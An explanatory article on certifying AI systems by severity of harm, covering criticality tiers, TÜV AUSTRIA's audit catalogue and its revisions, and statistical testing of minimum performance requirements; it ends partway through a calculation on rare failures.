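# Certifying AI systems by severity of harm: tiers, audit catalogues and re-assessment

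## What tiered certification of AI is and how it works in outline

Tiered certification of AI is a procedure in which an assessor checks an AI system against written requirements and, if the system meets them, issues a statement saying so. The requirements are stricter for systems that could cause people more harm if they failed. Some testing companies sell such certificates, some governments have written comparable procedures into law, and researchers have proposed versions for the most capable AI models. The details differ a good deal, but the main steps are much the same everywhere. Someone assigns the system to a tier, which determines the requirements. An auditor then checks the system against them, and an auditor checks it again after some time or after a change.

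Suppose a factory buys software that examines photographs of metal parts and sends scratched parts to a scrap bin. A mistake wastes a good part or lets a scratched one through to a customer. Nobody gets hurt, so the assessor puts the system in the lowest tier, where the requirements are modest. For example, the developer must show that it wrote down what counts as a scratch and tested the software on photographs that weren't used to build it. The auditor works through an audit catalogue, which lists the requirements and the proof expected for each. If proof is missing, the auditor records a nonconformity, which the developer must fix before receiving the certificate.

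Now the factory connects the same software to a robot arm that lifts the scratched parts off the belt, with people working beside it. The program is unchanged, but the system moves up a tier because a wrong output can now swing a heavy arm towards someone's hand. The developer may have to add an emergency stop that works without the software, tests with people in view, and protection against tampering, and the audit takes longer. The old certificate doesn't cover the new use, because a tier applies to a use of the software and not to the code. Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German expert platform on AI, likewise defines "criticality" as a measure of the dangers that can come from using an AI system in a specific context.

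The fourth step is re-assessment. The auditor returns at fixed intervals, often for a lighter monitoring audit, and also when the product changes, such as when it gets a new camera or a retrained model. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021), a white paper for the Austrian testing company TÜV AUSTRIA, forbids altering a model after certification and requires a follow-up audit for even a small update, though this audit is usually shorter than the original.

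### Who can assess, and what a certificate covers

Conformity assessment means showing that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes its forms by who does the assessment. The developer of the scratch sorter could test it and sign a declaration itself (first-party assessment), the factory, as the customer, could send its own engineers (second-party), or both could rely on a testing company with no stake in making or using the product (third-party). Only third-party assessment leads to certification in the strict sense.

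A maker's own declaration is cheaper, and for many products it is enough. According to Carnahan and Phelps, it generally suits cases where a failure to comply would have minor consequences, or where penalties and recalls can deal with bad products after the fact. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) lists high risks from non-compliance among the reasons for third-party testing. Ordinary product regulation therefore already has a crude form of tiering, in which higher risks call for a more independent assessor.

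Accreditation officially confirms that a certification body is competent and impartial. It does not assess any particular product. The chain of oversight ends with the accreditation bodies, which declare their own compliance with the standard that governs them, a first-party statement, and support it by evaluating one another.

A licence is a regulator's permission to sell or operate something, and doing so without one is illegal. A certificate is an assessor's finding, so the factory may run an uncertified sorter unless a law or customer requires certification. A government can combine the two by making certification a condition of sale. In the United States, for example, makers of radio transmitters must get a certificate from a private body that the Federal Communications Commission has approved, and those bodies must keep testing samples afterwards.

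Buyers of AI systems also need to know whether a certificate covers a product or a company. ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known international standard for AI certification, covers companies. IEC (2023), one of the two organisations behind it, describes its subject as an AI management system within an organisation, which means the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which a firm manages its work on AI. An auditor applying the standard to the robot's maker would check whether the firm has a procedure for assessing risks and follows it. The auditor would not measure how often this arm mistakes a glove for a scratched part, so a firm can hold the certificate and still ship a poor controller.

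Certifiers follow ISO/IEC 17065 for products and ISO/IEC 17021-1 for management systems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for those who audit AI management systems, and ISO (2025) notes that a scheme may combine this kind of audit with product certification. Winter and colleagues, writing about product certification, remark that it is often better for an audit to check that a process exists than to verify that the process is correct. In practice, then, a product certificate can also rest on a good deal of evidence about the people who made the product, which makes the two kinds of certification less distinct.

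### Why learned software is hard to certify

In conventional software, a programmer writes the rule. An auditor can find the line of code that rejects any part with a mark longer than two millimetres and ask whether that limit is right. The scratch sorter has no such line, because its developer used an algorithm to find the rule. The developer collected thousands of photographs and had people label each one "scratched" or "clean", and the algorithm found a rule that reproduces the labels. These photographs are the training data.

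In symbols, each example is a pair: an input *x*ᵢ (the photograph) and a label *z*ᵢ. The model is a function *f* with adjustable numbers Φ, often millions of them. Training searches for the values of Φ that make the total error on the examples as small as possible:

min over Φ of Σᵢ loss( *f*(*x*ᵢ, Φ), *z*ᵢ )

The loss measures how far the model's answer is from the label. Training produces a rule that nobody wrote and that is spread across the numbers in Φ. Winter and colleagues object to calling such a model a black box, since its developers can inspect and reproduce every calculation, but they concede that there are too many calculations for a person to grasp the process as a whole.

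*Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Böddinghaus and colleagues, 2022), which grew out of a workshop of German security officials, testing companies and researchers, sets out the main difficulties for auditors. The range of possible inputs is far too large to test exhaustively. Even for a small greyscale photograph, 100 pixels by 100 with 256 shades, the number of possible images has more than 24,000 digits. The model's behaviour also depends heavily on its training data, so careless labelling or tampering with the labels can do serious damage. And because the model's inner structure is hard to interpret, faults are difficult to find and repair.

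Mathematical proof is of limited help. Proving a program correct requires an exact statement of correct behaviour, and there is no formula for what a scratch looks like in a photograph. If there were, the developer would have programmed it instead of paying for labelled examples. Winter and colleagues accept that formal proof of correctness is out of reach for these systems, so their audit examines the data and the training method that produced the model.

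The remaining step is measurement, which depends on test data, labelled examples that the developer keeps out of training. The separation matters because a model can do very well on its training data by, in effect, memorising them. Developers sometimes report the training score as the test score, and Winter and colleagues warn that such errors are easy to make and often difficult to detect afterwards. Before looking at any score, an auditor therefore has reason to ask how and when the developer divided the data.

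Even a properly measured test score predicts future performance only if future inputs come from the same source as the test data. A mismatch between the two is called distribution shift, or a domain gap. If the factory replaces the lamps over the belt, or a new supplier delivers steel with a duller finish, the sorter begins to make mistakes although nobody has touched it. Winter and colleagues give the example of self-driving software built on data from American or European roads and then used in other regions, and they call handling such gaps an unsolved problem for certification. The best reason for re-assessment on set dates is that a rule triggered by software changes will miss changes in the system's surroundings.

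In 2022, Berghoff and colleagues scored the auditability of AI systems from 0 to 10 across several properties and stages of development. Traceability and risk management scored highest, performance was partly adequate, and security, safety, robustness and interpretability needed the most work. They said the scores came from experience and intuition, so the ranking deserves more weight than the numbers. The ranking is awkward for a tiered scheme because auditors were best able to check records and procedures, while the case for putting the robot in a higher tier rests on safety and robustness.

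### Severity, risk and the origin of the tiers

Severity is how bad the harm would be if it happened. Risk combines severity with likelihood, in the simplest version by multiplying them. Suppose the sorter misjudges one part in a hundred and each mistake costs five euros. At 10,000 parts a day, the mistakes cost 500 euros a day. Suppose the robot makes a dangerous movement, one that could kill, once in a billion movements. At 10,000 movements a day, a dangerous movement would occur about once every 270 years. A severity scale puts the robot above the sorter however reliable the robot is. On a risk scale, the robot's maker could use the one-in-a-billion figure to argue for a lower tier.

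The problem with that argument is that the audit is supposed to establish the figure. If the maker's estimate of reliability decides the tier, it also decides how closely auditors will examine the estimate. Severity is easier to judge before there is any evidence about performance, which is a reason to use it alone. But a scale based only on severity makes fewer distinctions. It puts a system whose every output a person reviews in the same tier as one that acts unsupervised if the worst outcome is the same, and with some imagination one can connect almost any software to a death. One intermediate design, described by Berghoff and colleagues, replaces likelihood with dependence, meaning how far people rely on the system's decisions or have to submit to them.

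Engineers graded safety equipment long before AI certification was proposed. The international standard IEC 61508, for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels. To find the level a safety device needs, an engineer estimates how often an accident would happen without it and divides that by the tolerable rate. If an unguarded press would injure someone once in ten years and the tolerable rate is once in 5,000 years, the device must cut the risk 500-fold. That falls in level 2, which covers reductions of 100 to 1,000 times in equipment that has to act only occasionally. Each further level is ten times as demanding. Aircraft software and cars also have graded safety levels.

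Germany's Data Ethics Commission (2019) applied the idea to algorithms in general. The federal government had set up this expert body in July 2018 and given it a year to recommend rules for data, algorithms and AI. Its Opinion of October 2019 sorted algorithmic systems into a five-level "criticality pyramid".

| Level | Potential for harm | Measures proposed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | No special measures; the ordinary quality requirements for products apply |
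| 2 | Some | Labelling, a published risk assessment, disclosure to supervisory bodies, checks after the system is in use, audits |
| 3 | Regular or significant | In addition, approval before use, for example a licence |
| 4 | Serious | In addition, closer oversight, possibly through a live connection to the regulator; possibly publication of the factors behind a decision and their weights |
| 5 | Untenable | Complete or partial ban |

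The level depends on both the severity and the likelihood of harm. Under severity, the Data Ethics Commission counted the rights at stake, the harm to each individual, the number of people affected and the damage to society as a whole, which may exceed the sum of the individual harms. Under likelihood, it counted the algorithm's part in the decision, the complexity of the decision and whether its effects are reversible. The Commission gave no formula for combining these factors and left the legislator to develop an assessment scheme. Until one exists, the pyramid gives only limited guidance on real cases. The scratch sorter plainly belongs on level 1, but the robot's potential for harm could be classed as either "significant" or "serious", and that choice determines whether the regulator gets a live connection.

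Public supervisory institutions would decide on approval at levels 3 and 4, which makes that approval a licence rather than a certificate. The Commission also favoured work on quality standards for audits and thought a quality seal, voluntary or mandatory, might reassure consumers and reward careful developers, but it treated these as additions to state oversight.

The German commission wanted its scheme to become an EU regulation. In April 2021 the European Commission published its draft AI Act, which sorts uses of AI into classes from minimal to unacceptable risk. According to Plattform Lernende Systeme, the draft rests on the same concept of criticality as the German scheme. A month earlier, Winter and colleagues had presented the criticality levels that TÜV AUSTRIA would use and named the German pyramid as one of their two models. They kept the principle that requirements rise with the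 potential for harm, but reduced the levels to four and replaced the regulator with a private certifier. They also dropped likelihood, so the level depends only on the worst consequence of a failure.

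## TÜV AUSTRIA's certificate: four criticality levels and a 200-point catalogue

TÜV AUSTRIA, a testing company, designed its AI certificate with the Institute for Machine Learning at Johannes Kepler University Linz. Winter and colleagues, from both institutions, published the criticality levels and a sample of the audit catalogue in March 2021. The certificate is voluntary, and developers pay for it mainly to reassure customers. Each certificate covers one application used for one purpose.

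### Setting the level

The criticality level (CL) depends on what could happen if the system failed to do what its developer promises.

| Level | Worst consequence of failure (examples) | What the developer must show |
|---|---|---|
| CL 1 | No harm to living beings, no loss of confidential data, no ethical or privacy concerns | Competent development that meets basic minimum requirements |
| CL 2 | Limited, temporary injury; non-critical data or services unavailable for a time; a breach of ethical principles that harms no identifiable person | Development to industry standards and current best practice |
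| CL 3 | Death or lifelong impairment; damage to the environment; manipulated data with severe financial consequences; attackers in control of the system | Great care in development and documentation; safety and security measures beyond the usual best practice |
| CL 4 | Many deaths or lifelong impairments; permanent damage to the environment; loss of information that threatens the organisation's existence; a long outage of data or services it cannot do without | Everything at CL 3, plus formal securing and validation of all components |

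These harms lie on several dimensions, including injury, confidentiality, privacy, the environment and ethics, and Winter and colleagues say that their list is not complete. The highest level on any single dimension becomes the level of the whole system:

CL = max(CL for injury, CL for data, CL for the environment, CL for ethics, …)

Software that checks a company's incoming invoices can't injure anyone, so it is at level 1 for injury. But if someone could tamper with it and divert large payments, it is at level 3 for data, and the whole system is CL 3. Taking the maximum prevents low levels on four dimensions from hiding a high level on the fifth. It also puts the invoice checker on the same level as a robot arm that could kill a worker, and the published entries don't show why a system reached its level.

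Each entry in the catalogue has a level, and the levels are cumulative. To be certified at CL 2, a system must satisfy every entry marked 1 or 2.

The definitions leave some cases unclear. A worker who loses a fingertip has suffered more than the temporary injury of CL 2, but may not be impaired for life, as CL 3 requires. "Living beings" is broader than "people", so read literally, CL 3 includes a robot lawnmower that could kill a hedgehog. CL 4 sets no number for "many". An auditor has to settle such cases by judgement. Winter and colleagues place the decision in the preparation phase, but they also write of the "desired" level and don't say who decides if the developer and auditor disagree. The developer has a strong reason to argue for CL 2, because the 2021 catalogue went no higher.

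### What the catalogue contains

The catalogue has three chapters. The chapter on secure software development covers practices any software firm should follow, such as training programmers, testing for security holes and distributing patches. The chapter on functional requirements covers the machine-learning model from the business case through data collection, training and testing to daily operation. The chapter on ethics and data protection applies to systems that use personal data or directly affect people. It covers human supervision, unjustified discrimination and data storage.

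Winter and colleagues give the total as 33 sections with about 200 requirements, but their own lists add up to 56 sections: 21 on software security, 12 on functional requirements, 9 on ethics and 14 on data protection. The first two chapters alone add up to 33, so that figure apparently leaves out ethics and data protection. It is unclear whether the 200 requirements leave them out too. *Solution*, TÜV AUSTRIA's web page on the certificate, lists the same 21, 12, 9 and 14 categories.

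A developer who applies receives only the requirements part of the catalogue, which explains the purpose of each subject area and which anyone may request by email. The auditor's part, which contains further proof requirements and notes, stays confidential. One advantage is that developers can't tailor their documents to the auditor's notes. The drawback is that a buyer or rival certifier can't tell how strict the checks are or whether two auditors would apply them the same way. This matters because Winter and colleagues themselves say that trust in the auditors' competence and experienced judgement plays a crucial role in most certification.

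The paper includes one section of the catalogue, on model selection, with the proof expected for each of its six entries. In the table, validation data are the examples a developer uses to compare versions of a model during development, and feature engineering means computing useful inputs from the raw data. "Critical" marks an entry that the developer must fully satisfy to get the certificate.

| Entry | Applies from | Critical | Proof |
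|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning approach | CL 1 | No | Reasons why the task needs learning from labelled examples and why other methods can't solve it well enough |
| Training and validation data | CL 1 | Yes | A justified method of splitting the data; representative parts; no leakage between them |
| Test set | CL 1 | Yes | Representative data that nobody used during development; evaluation after development; a result that meets the minimum performance requirements |
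| Feature engineering | CL 1 | No | Suitable, documented methods that experts in the subject and in machine learning have checked |
| Field test | CL 2 | Yes | Successful use on entirely new data under safe and realistic conditions; performance that satisfies domain experts and auditors; thorough documentation |
| Implementation | CL 2 | No | Correct algorithms; an established software library, or a reason for writing the code in-house; security problems and bugs resolved |

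The field test requirement gets stricter at higher criticality levels. CL 1 requires no field test, so the developer of the scratch sorter could get a certificate by testing the software only on stored photographs. At CL 2 the developer must run it over the factory's belt and document the result, but an independent certificate can still rely on a test that the developer conducted alone. From CL 3 an independent third party, such as an auditor or a customer, must supervise the demonstration and validate it.

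Winter and colleagues write that a system must fulfil every entry at its level and below. If that were strictly so, labelling some entries "critical" would be superfluous, so auditors presumably accept partial fulfilment of the others. How much they accept is not public, and here the confidential notes could make a large difference to the outcome.

### From gap analysis to recertification

The developer starts with a gap analysis, going through the requirements part to find missing safety measures, undocumented processes and missing evidence, and fixes these gaps before the auditors arrive. At the kick-off meeting, auditors and developers then define what the certificate will cover. For the scratch sorter, they would have to decide whether it covers the camera and the lamps or only the software.

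In the document review that follows, the auditors read the process descriptions, specifications and assignments of responsibility, and judge whether these are adequate for the chosen level. They then interview the people responsible for each process to find out, according to TÜV AUSTRIA, whether staff carry out the processes as documented. For example, a firm's written rules may require two people to label every photograph, but the person who runs the labelling may explain that there was only time for one person to do it.

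In the technical inspection, the auditors examine meeting logs, test reports, measurement results and the documentation of the monitoring program. They deliver their findings in a written report and an oral presentation. The report lists what they examined, how they did so, and what they found, good and bad, and divides nonconformities into substantial and non-substantial ones. If the audit succeeds, TÜV AUSTRIA issues the certificate. The company estimates that the whole process takes three to four months from the order.

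The certificate is valid for three years. It requires a monitoring audit every year, making two before recertification, and another after any major change to the application.

A stricter rule requires a follow-up audit after even a small update to the model. The two rules are compatible if "application" means the whole product. A redesigned screen for the machine operator would then matter only if the change was major, while even one night of retraining the model on new photographs would always require a follow-up audit. The catalogue also requires a guarantee that the finished model computes exactly the same function when copied to another computer, because software libraries differ in small ways even when they read the same file format.

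The requirement is strict because retraining can change any of the model's numbers. The burden is modest for a firm that retrains once a year, but a firm that retrains every week would need about fifty follow-up audits a year, and would probably either stop retraining or do without the certificate. Leaving the model unchanged doesn't protect against distribution shift. Winter and colleagues simply assume that the incoming data stay more or less stable until recertification.

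### A score of 99% that should fail

One of their examples shows how an auditor can find a serious fault in a file where all the arithmetic is correct. Suppose a developer has built software that screens patients for an illness, and the specification requires at least 95% accuracy. The test set contains 10,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill, and the model is 99% accurate on it.

A developer can provide all the proof required by the catalogue's entry on the test set even if the model has learned to answer "healthy" every time. The data can be representative and kept out of training, the evaluation can come after development, and the score can be above the minimum. If 100 of the 10,000 people tested are ill, the model is right about the 9,900 healthy people and wrong about everyone who is ill.

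Now compare a second, invented model that finds 80 of the 100 ill patients and raises a false alarm for 300 healthy ones. It is right 80 + 9,600 = 9,680 times, an accuracy of 96.8%. By the developer's own measure it is the worse model, although it is the only one of the two that detects anything. The useful measure here is recall, the share of ill patients that the model finds:

recall = ill patients found / all ill patients

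The first model has a recall of 0% and the second 80%. Recall alone isn't enough either, because a model that classifies every case as ill reaches 100%, so the developer also needs a limit on false alarms.

The nonconformity belongs under a different entry, where the auditor judges whether the minimum performance requirements make sense for the task. An auditor who checked only the test-set entry would have passed the model. To catch the fault, an auditor has to know that the illness is rare and check the software's results for the people who have it. This is a fair argument for human auditors, but it also shows that the outcome depends heavily on the individual auditor.

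If missing the illness could kill a patient, the system in this example is CL 3, and TÜV AUSTRIA could not have certified it in 2021.

### The limits of the 2021 design

The catalogue covered only CL 1 and CL 2. Winter and colleagues called this a bottom-up approach, which starts with the low-risk applications that industry mostly builds and extends the catalogue to higher levels with experience. They also limited it because they thought distribution shift, an unsolved problem, might affect high-risk systems such as self-driving cars. They described fully autonomous robots in workspaces shared with people as still some time away from certification.

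The scheme set tiers by severity of harm but could not certify the severe cases, so the scratch sorter was eligible and the robot arm beside the workers was not. This limit was honest, and certifying the arm with an inadequate catalogue would have been worse. But the levels made fewer distinctions in practice than the table suggests, because they only separated harmless systems from those that could cause minor harm and excluded the rest.

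CL 4 requires the developer to formally secure and validate all components, but the same paper rules out formal proof of correctness for learned models. If "formally" means by formal proof, no learned system can reach CL 4. The word could instead mean "by a documented procedure", but CL 3 already requires documentation and processes beyond best practice, so it is hard to see what CL 4's requirement would add.

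The catalogue was also limited to supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. Winter and colleagues explain why with AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and receives a reward for good results. There is no list of correct moves to test it against. They argue that certifying that the program avoids "silly" moves wouldn't help either, because a move that looks silly may win the game, and a rule against it would make the program weaker. This argument is persuasive for Go, but less so for a robot arm working near people, where most of us would gladly accept a speed limit that reduces output. Even if no one can certify that each decision is the best one, it may still be possible to certify that a system stays within fixed bounds.

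By October 2023 the company had revised the levels. In TÜV AUSTRIA's slides *Trusted AI* (2023), CL 3 now includes the organisational harms of the old CL 4, such as a long outage of critical services, along with serious ethical or privacy concerns. CL 4 is now labelled "unacceptable", and its examples are social scoring by governments and talking toys that encourage children to do dangerous things. *Trusted AI* calls for a ban on such systems.

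This removed the impossible requirement but changed the basis of the top level. CL 1 to CL 3 depend on what happens if the system fails, whereas social scoring is objectionable when it works as intended. The revision also dropped the distinction between systems that could kill someone and systems that could kill many, so both are now presumably CL 3. By then the catalogue had grown to about 300 requirements for low- and medium-risk systems, and the criteria for high-risk ones were still in preparation.

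### The 2025 edition

The second edition appeared in September 2025, when *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) described a catalogue also meant for safety-critical uses. A research project at Johannes Kepler University (JKU) had set out to extend the catalogue to these uses, and ran from March 2022 to February 2025 according to JKU's *Zertifizierung von Machine Learning Systemen*. The catalogue keeps its three chapters, under slightly different names, and its requirements now refer to the EU AI Act. For systems with relevant security risks, it supplies only a baseline, and the developer needs separate certification under a security standard.

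Schweighofer and colleagues leave the four levels out of their new account of the catalogue, and TÜV AUSTRIA's web page doesn't mention them either, so it is uncertain whether auditors still assign one. Risk is now reflected in the minimum performance requirements, which the developer derives from the business case, its legal obligations and a risk assessment. A system that could hurt people would have to reach higher thresholds instead of satisfying more catalogue entries.

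That allows finer distinctions than four levels do. But buyers could quickly compare two certificates by their levels, whereas a threshold means little to someone who doesn't know the application. The change also gives the developer more influence over how demanding the test is, because it carries out the risk assessment and proposes the figures. The auditor can object, as in the illness example, but has no fixed table of harms to cite.

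The functional chapter now has 13 sections, up from 12. For each section, Schweighofer and colleagues list typical mistakes from their audits, and the table gives a selection.

| Section | Subject | Mistakes that auditors found |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use case definition | Purpose, business context and people involved | An unrealistic goal; a task that simple rules from an expert could have solved |
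| 2. Quality characteristics, risk assessment and management | Required qualities, performance thresholds and risks | No thought for users who try to manipulate the system; no check of its class under the AI Act |
| 3. Application domain definition | The conditions and inputs the system is for | Data only from Germany, Austria and Switzerland for a product meant for all of Europe |
| 4. Data collection | Sources and labelling | Under-represented groups; operating conditions imitated with image filters instead of photographed |
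| 5. Data analysis | Composition and consistency of the data | Many duplicates; inputs that largely repeat one another |
| 6. Data pre-processing | Cleaning and converting the data | Categories turned into numbers in a way that doesn't suit the model |
| 7. Model development | Choice of method and measures; traceable training | A deep neural network with no reason why a simpler method wouldn't do; accuracy as the only measure; too small a test set |
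| 8. Quantitative model inspection | Measured performance on held-out data | Statistical tests missing or wrong; test data unlike the real conditions |
| 9. Qualitative model inspection | Individual decisions and unusual cases | Attention only to cases that came out as hoped; systematic faults ignored because the overall score was good |
| 10. Explainability and interpretability | Methods for finding out how a model might fail | An explanation taken as a sign that the prediction is trustworthy |
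| 11. Operation | Monitoring in use | Changes in the incoming data that nobody noticed |
| 12. Failure handling | What happens when the model can't cope | No log of when the fallback took over; input checks never tested separately |
| 13. Transparency and communication | Technical documents and user guides | Nobody responsible for parts of the documentation; no history of changes |

Most of the mistakes are ordinary, which makes the list believable. Any auditor with a checklist would spot some of them, such as the missing change history. Spotting others requires an understanding of both the data and the field. For example, an image filter that darkens a photograph may not reproduce what a camera records at dusk, but a reader of the test report would see only the word "dusk". TÜV AUSTRIA gave a similar example from health care, where a training set contained only light skin tones.

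Schweighofer and colleagues list mistakes found in several audits of systems in production, but they don't say how many audits there were, how often each mistake occurred, or how many applicants failed. The list is evidence that audits find real faults, though nobody can tell from it whether certified systems go on to fail less often than uncertified ones.

The new edition is stricter about changes to a model. In 2021 the follow-up audit was usually shorter than the original audit. Schweighofer and colleagues argue that the statistical guarantees hold only for the exact model tested, so an altered model should go through the same assessments as its predecessor. They add continuous monitoring after certification, to raise an alarm when performance drops or the incoming data change. They leave open what should happen when a customer adapts a certified model to its own needs, and who would then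 be legally responsible.

### What the certificate is worth

Schweighofer and colleagues use "certification" to mean a statement that a system meets the requirements of this catalogue. The approach is not part of an accredited scheme, nor is it the assessment by a notified body that the AI Act requires for some systems. Companies can also use the catalogue to audit themselves.

They say there was nothing suitable to be accredited against. The accredited schemes of the time covered management practices or single aspects of performance. Researchers were still working on the technical questions, and methods changed so fast that standards bodies struggled to set requirements. They expect their approach to meet the coming European standards and intend to align the catalogue with them. Until then, a developer who holds the certificate has useful evidence about its product, but must separately show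 that it complies with the law.

The lack of accreditation matters more because the company also sells help with getting its certificate. In 2021, developers had to do the gap analysis themselves. In 2023, TÜV AUSTRIA and a research centre, the Software Competence Center Hagenberg, founded the joint venture TRUSTIFAI to test and certify AI. Land Oberösterreich's *Österreichs erstes KI-Zertifizierungszentrum startet in OÖ* (2023), a press paper from the government of Upper Austria, describes preliminary audits in which TRUSTIFAI helps firms find where they depart from the catalogue. TÜV AUSTRIA (2025) advertises workshops, gap analyses, risk classification and preparation for its own certificate, and quotes the service's managing director as saying, "Our services guarantee success."

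Preparation can improve the product, because a firm that learns early that its test set is too small can still collect more data. But a group that has charged a client for preparation will find it awkward to fail that client afterwards. Separate teams for preparation and certification would reduce the conflict, though the group would still earn money from both. An accreditation body would examine this arrangement. Without one, and with the auditor's part of the catalogue confidential, buyers have to rely largely on TÜV AUSTRIA's reputation.

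## How TÜV AUSTRIA tests a claim about performance

TÜV AUSTRIA's rules for measurement follow a principle called functional trustworthiness. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms set out this principle in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023), in protest at the draft EU AI Act. They complained that the draft required a huge volume of documents but set no testable level of quality. Doms worked for TÜV AUSTRIA, so the company had a commercial interest in the argument.

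The principle requires the developer to define the application domain precisely enough for someone to draw random examples from it, derive minimum performance requirements (MPRs) from the risks, and test the finished model on independently drawn examples. Nessler and colleagues claimed that a trustworthy system differs from a carelessly assembled one only in the precision of its domain definition and in this testing. Two years later Schweighofer and colleagues, a group that included Nessler and both of his earlier colleagues, called it an illusion that performance tests alone could show a system to be trustworthy. The later view is sounder because a score doesn't reveal how the developer handled the data.

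### The application domain

A domain definition describes where the inputs come from, lists technical conditions such as lighting and image resolution, and gives a procedure for drawing samples. Schweighofer and colleagues illustrate it with a system that finds scratches in the paint of metal parts, much like the scratch sorter. A company can use the first two parts of the definition to decide whether its metal parts and camera qualify, while the sampling procedure determines what the score means.

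Suppose 80% of the parts are blue and 20% are red. If the developer picks parts at random from production, then

accuracy = 0.8 × accuracy on blue + 0.2 × accuracy on red

A model that judges every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly scores 80%. If the developer tests equal numbers of each colour, the same model scores 50%. To reach 80% on that sample, a model must judge at least 60% of the red parts correctly, even if it is perfect on the blue ones.

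The random sample is better for estimating how many mistakes the factory should expect in a day, and the balanced one is better for checking whether the model works on both colours. A separate threshold for each colour would be safer, but it requires enough red parts. A random sample of 200 contains about 40 red parts, and under the statistical test described below, a model would have to judge all 40 correctly to show that it is more than 90% accurate on red.

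People can read the written definition differently, so Schweighofer and colleagues appeal to the "average informed user", by analogy with the average consumer in product liability law. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) offers a more formal method, which divides the domain into classes, such as black dogs and brown dogs, and draws test cases from each class in proportion to how often it occurs in reality. This specifies exactly how to draw test cases, but it requires knowing the frequencies, and a class that nobody thought of gets no test cases.

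### From a risk to a threshold

In ordinary risk management, an engineer takes the likelihood of a component failure as given. Nessler and colleagues point out that the developer of a learned model has to set this likelihood as a target, called an MPR, and then meet it.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) considers software that has to detect a certain sign while an aircraft is taxiing. A fault tree, a diagram of how smaller failures combine into an accident, leads to the requirement that the software miss the sign in fewer than 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. But the camera takes several pictures of each sign, and the software confirms a detection only after finding the sign in enough of them, so the developer must convert the limit into one for single pictures.

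Suppose, as an invented example, that the software takes five pictures of a sign and must detect it in at least three, so it misses the sign if it fails on three or more. If these failures were independent, the software could fail on about 2.75% of single pictures and still meet the limit. But mist that hides the sign in one picture will probably hide it in the next. If all five pictures always failed together, the software could fail on only 0.02% of single pictures, a limit more than a hundred times stricter. An auditor therefore needs to check whether conditions such as mist make failures occur together before accepting 97.25% per picture as the threshold.

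### Testing against a 90% requirement

Suppose the MPR is 90% accuracy and the model is right on 94 of 100 test examples. The true accuracy, the share it would get right across the whole domain, is unknown. The test compares two hypotheses about it:

H₀: true accuracy ≤ 0.9 (the model is not good enough)

H₁: true accuracy > 0.9

Schweighofer and colleagues use their symbol for the observed accuracy in both hypotheses. This must be a slip, since comparing an observed accuracy of 0.94 with 0.9 doesn't require a statistical test.

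The auditor works out how often a model with a true accuracy of exactly 90% would do at least this well by luck. This probability is the p-value:

p = Σ C(100, *k*) × 0.9ᵏ × 0.1¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 94 to 100, = 0.117

Here C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* examples the model gets right. At the usual significance level of 5%, the model passes only if p is at most 0.05, so it fails. If it got 188 out of 200 right, which is also 94%, p would be 0.032 and it would pass.

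The 5% level limits how often an inadequate model passes, but not how often a good model fails by chance. The table shows what happens to a model whose true accuracy is 94%.

| Test examples | Correct answers needed to pass | Chance that the 94% model fails |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96 | 72% |
| 200 | 188 | 42% |
| 400 | 371 | 12.5% |

With 200 examples, a model that comfortably meets the requirement fails the test more than two times in five. A failed test is therefore weak evidence that a model is bad, and the developer understandably wants to try again.

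### Many requirements and one test set

Most systems have several MPRs, for example on recall, on false alarms and on each colour of part. Suppose a model meets none of ten requirements but is right at the limit on each, and the ten results are independent. At a level of 5% per test, the chance of at least one false pass is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each of the ten tests then has a level of 0.5%, and the chance of at least one false pass falls to just under 5%. The correction also raises the pass mark for 200 examples from 188 to 191, so the 94% model now fails any given requirement 77% of the time.

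Schweighofer and colleagues want this kind of control over the whole set of MPRs. That is stricter than necessary for certification if the developer has to pass all ten tests. A model that falls short on just one requirement has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, and the other nine tests can only lower its chance of being certified. The 40% matters when someone quotes a single result from the audit report, or can pick the best of several attempts.

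Even without the correction, a model that truly reaches 94% on each of ten independent requirements of 90% would pass all ten tests only about four times in a thousand. A developer with many MPRs therefore needs a much larger test set than the one in the example.

### When the test data leak

These calculations all assume that the test examples are independent of the training data. If information about the test examples has leaked into training, the result can be worthless even if the p-value is tiny.

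One well-known leak occurred in a 2017 model for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays. The dataset held 112,120 images from 30,805 patients, an average of about 3.6 per patient. The developers randomly assigned 80% of the images to training and 20% to validation. If a patient had four images and one was in the validation set, the chance that at least one of the other three was in the training set was more than 99%. According to Schweighofer and colleagues, the model memorised features of individual patients and used them to predict the diagnosis. When the developers later kept all of a patient's images in the same set, the measured performance dropped.

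This can happen even when no two files are identical, so a search for duplicates wouldn't have found the problem. An auditor has to ask what the images have in common. In the factory, forty photographs might show the same part from slightly different angles.

Correctly splitting the data into training and test sets doesn't always reveal that a model has learned a shortcut. Schweighofer and colleagues describe a model that identifies birds by their calls. If the recordings of each species come from a different source with its own audio format, the model can learn the formats and ignore the birds. It will do well on test recordings from the same sources but fail on recordings from new sources. One way to find such shortcuts in tabular data is to train a model on each input column alone and be suspicious if a single column gives nearly perfect results.

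Developers can also leak information about test data into training through what they remember. Nessler and colleagues therefore reject fixed test sets for certification. They argue that, with a certificate at stake, nobody could rule out that knowledge of such a set would influence training. They want a fresh random sample drawn after training, which is more expensive but removes the opportunity for this leak.

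### Failures too rare to test

A requirement of 90% may suit a scratch sorter. When a failure could injure someone, the acceptable rate is much lower and the test has to be much longer. Suppose the limit is one failure in 1,000 trials. A system exactly at the limit gets through *n* independent trials without failing with probability 0.999ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this has to be 5% or less:

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

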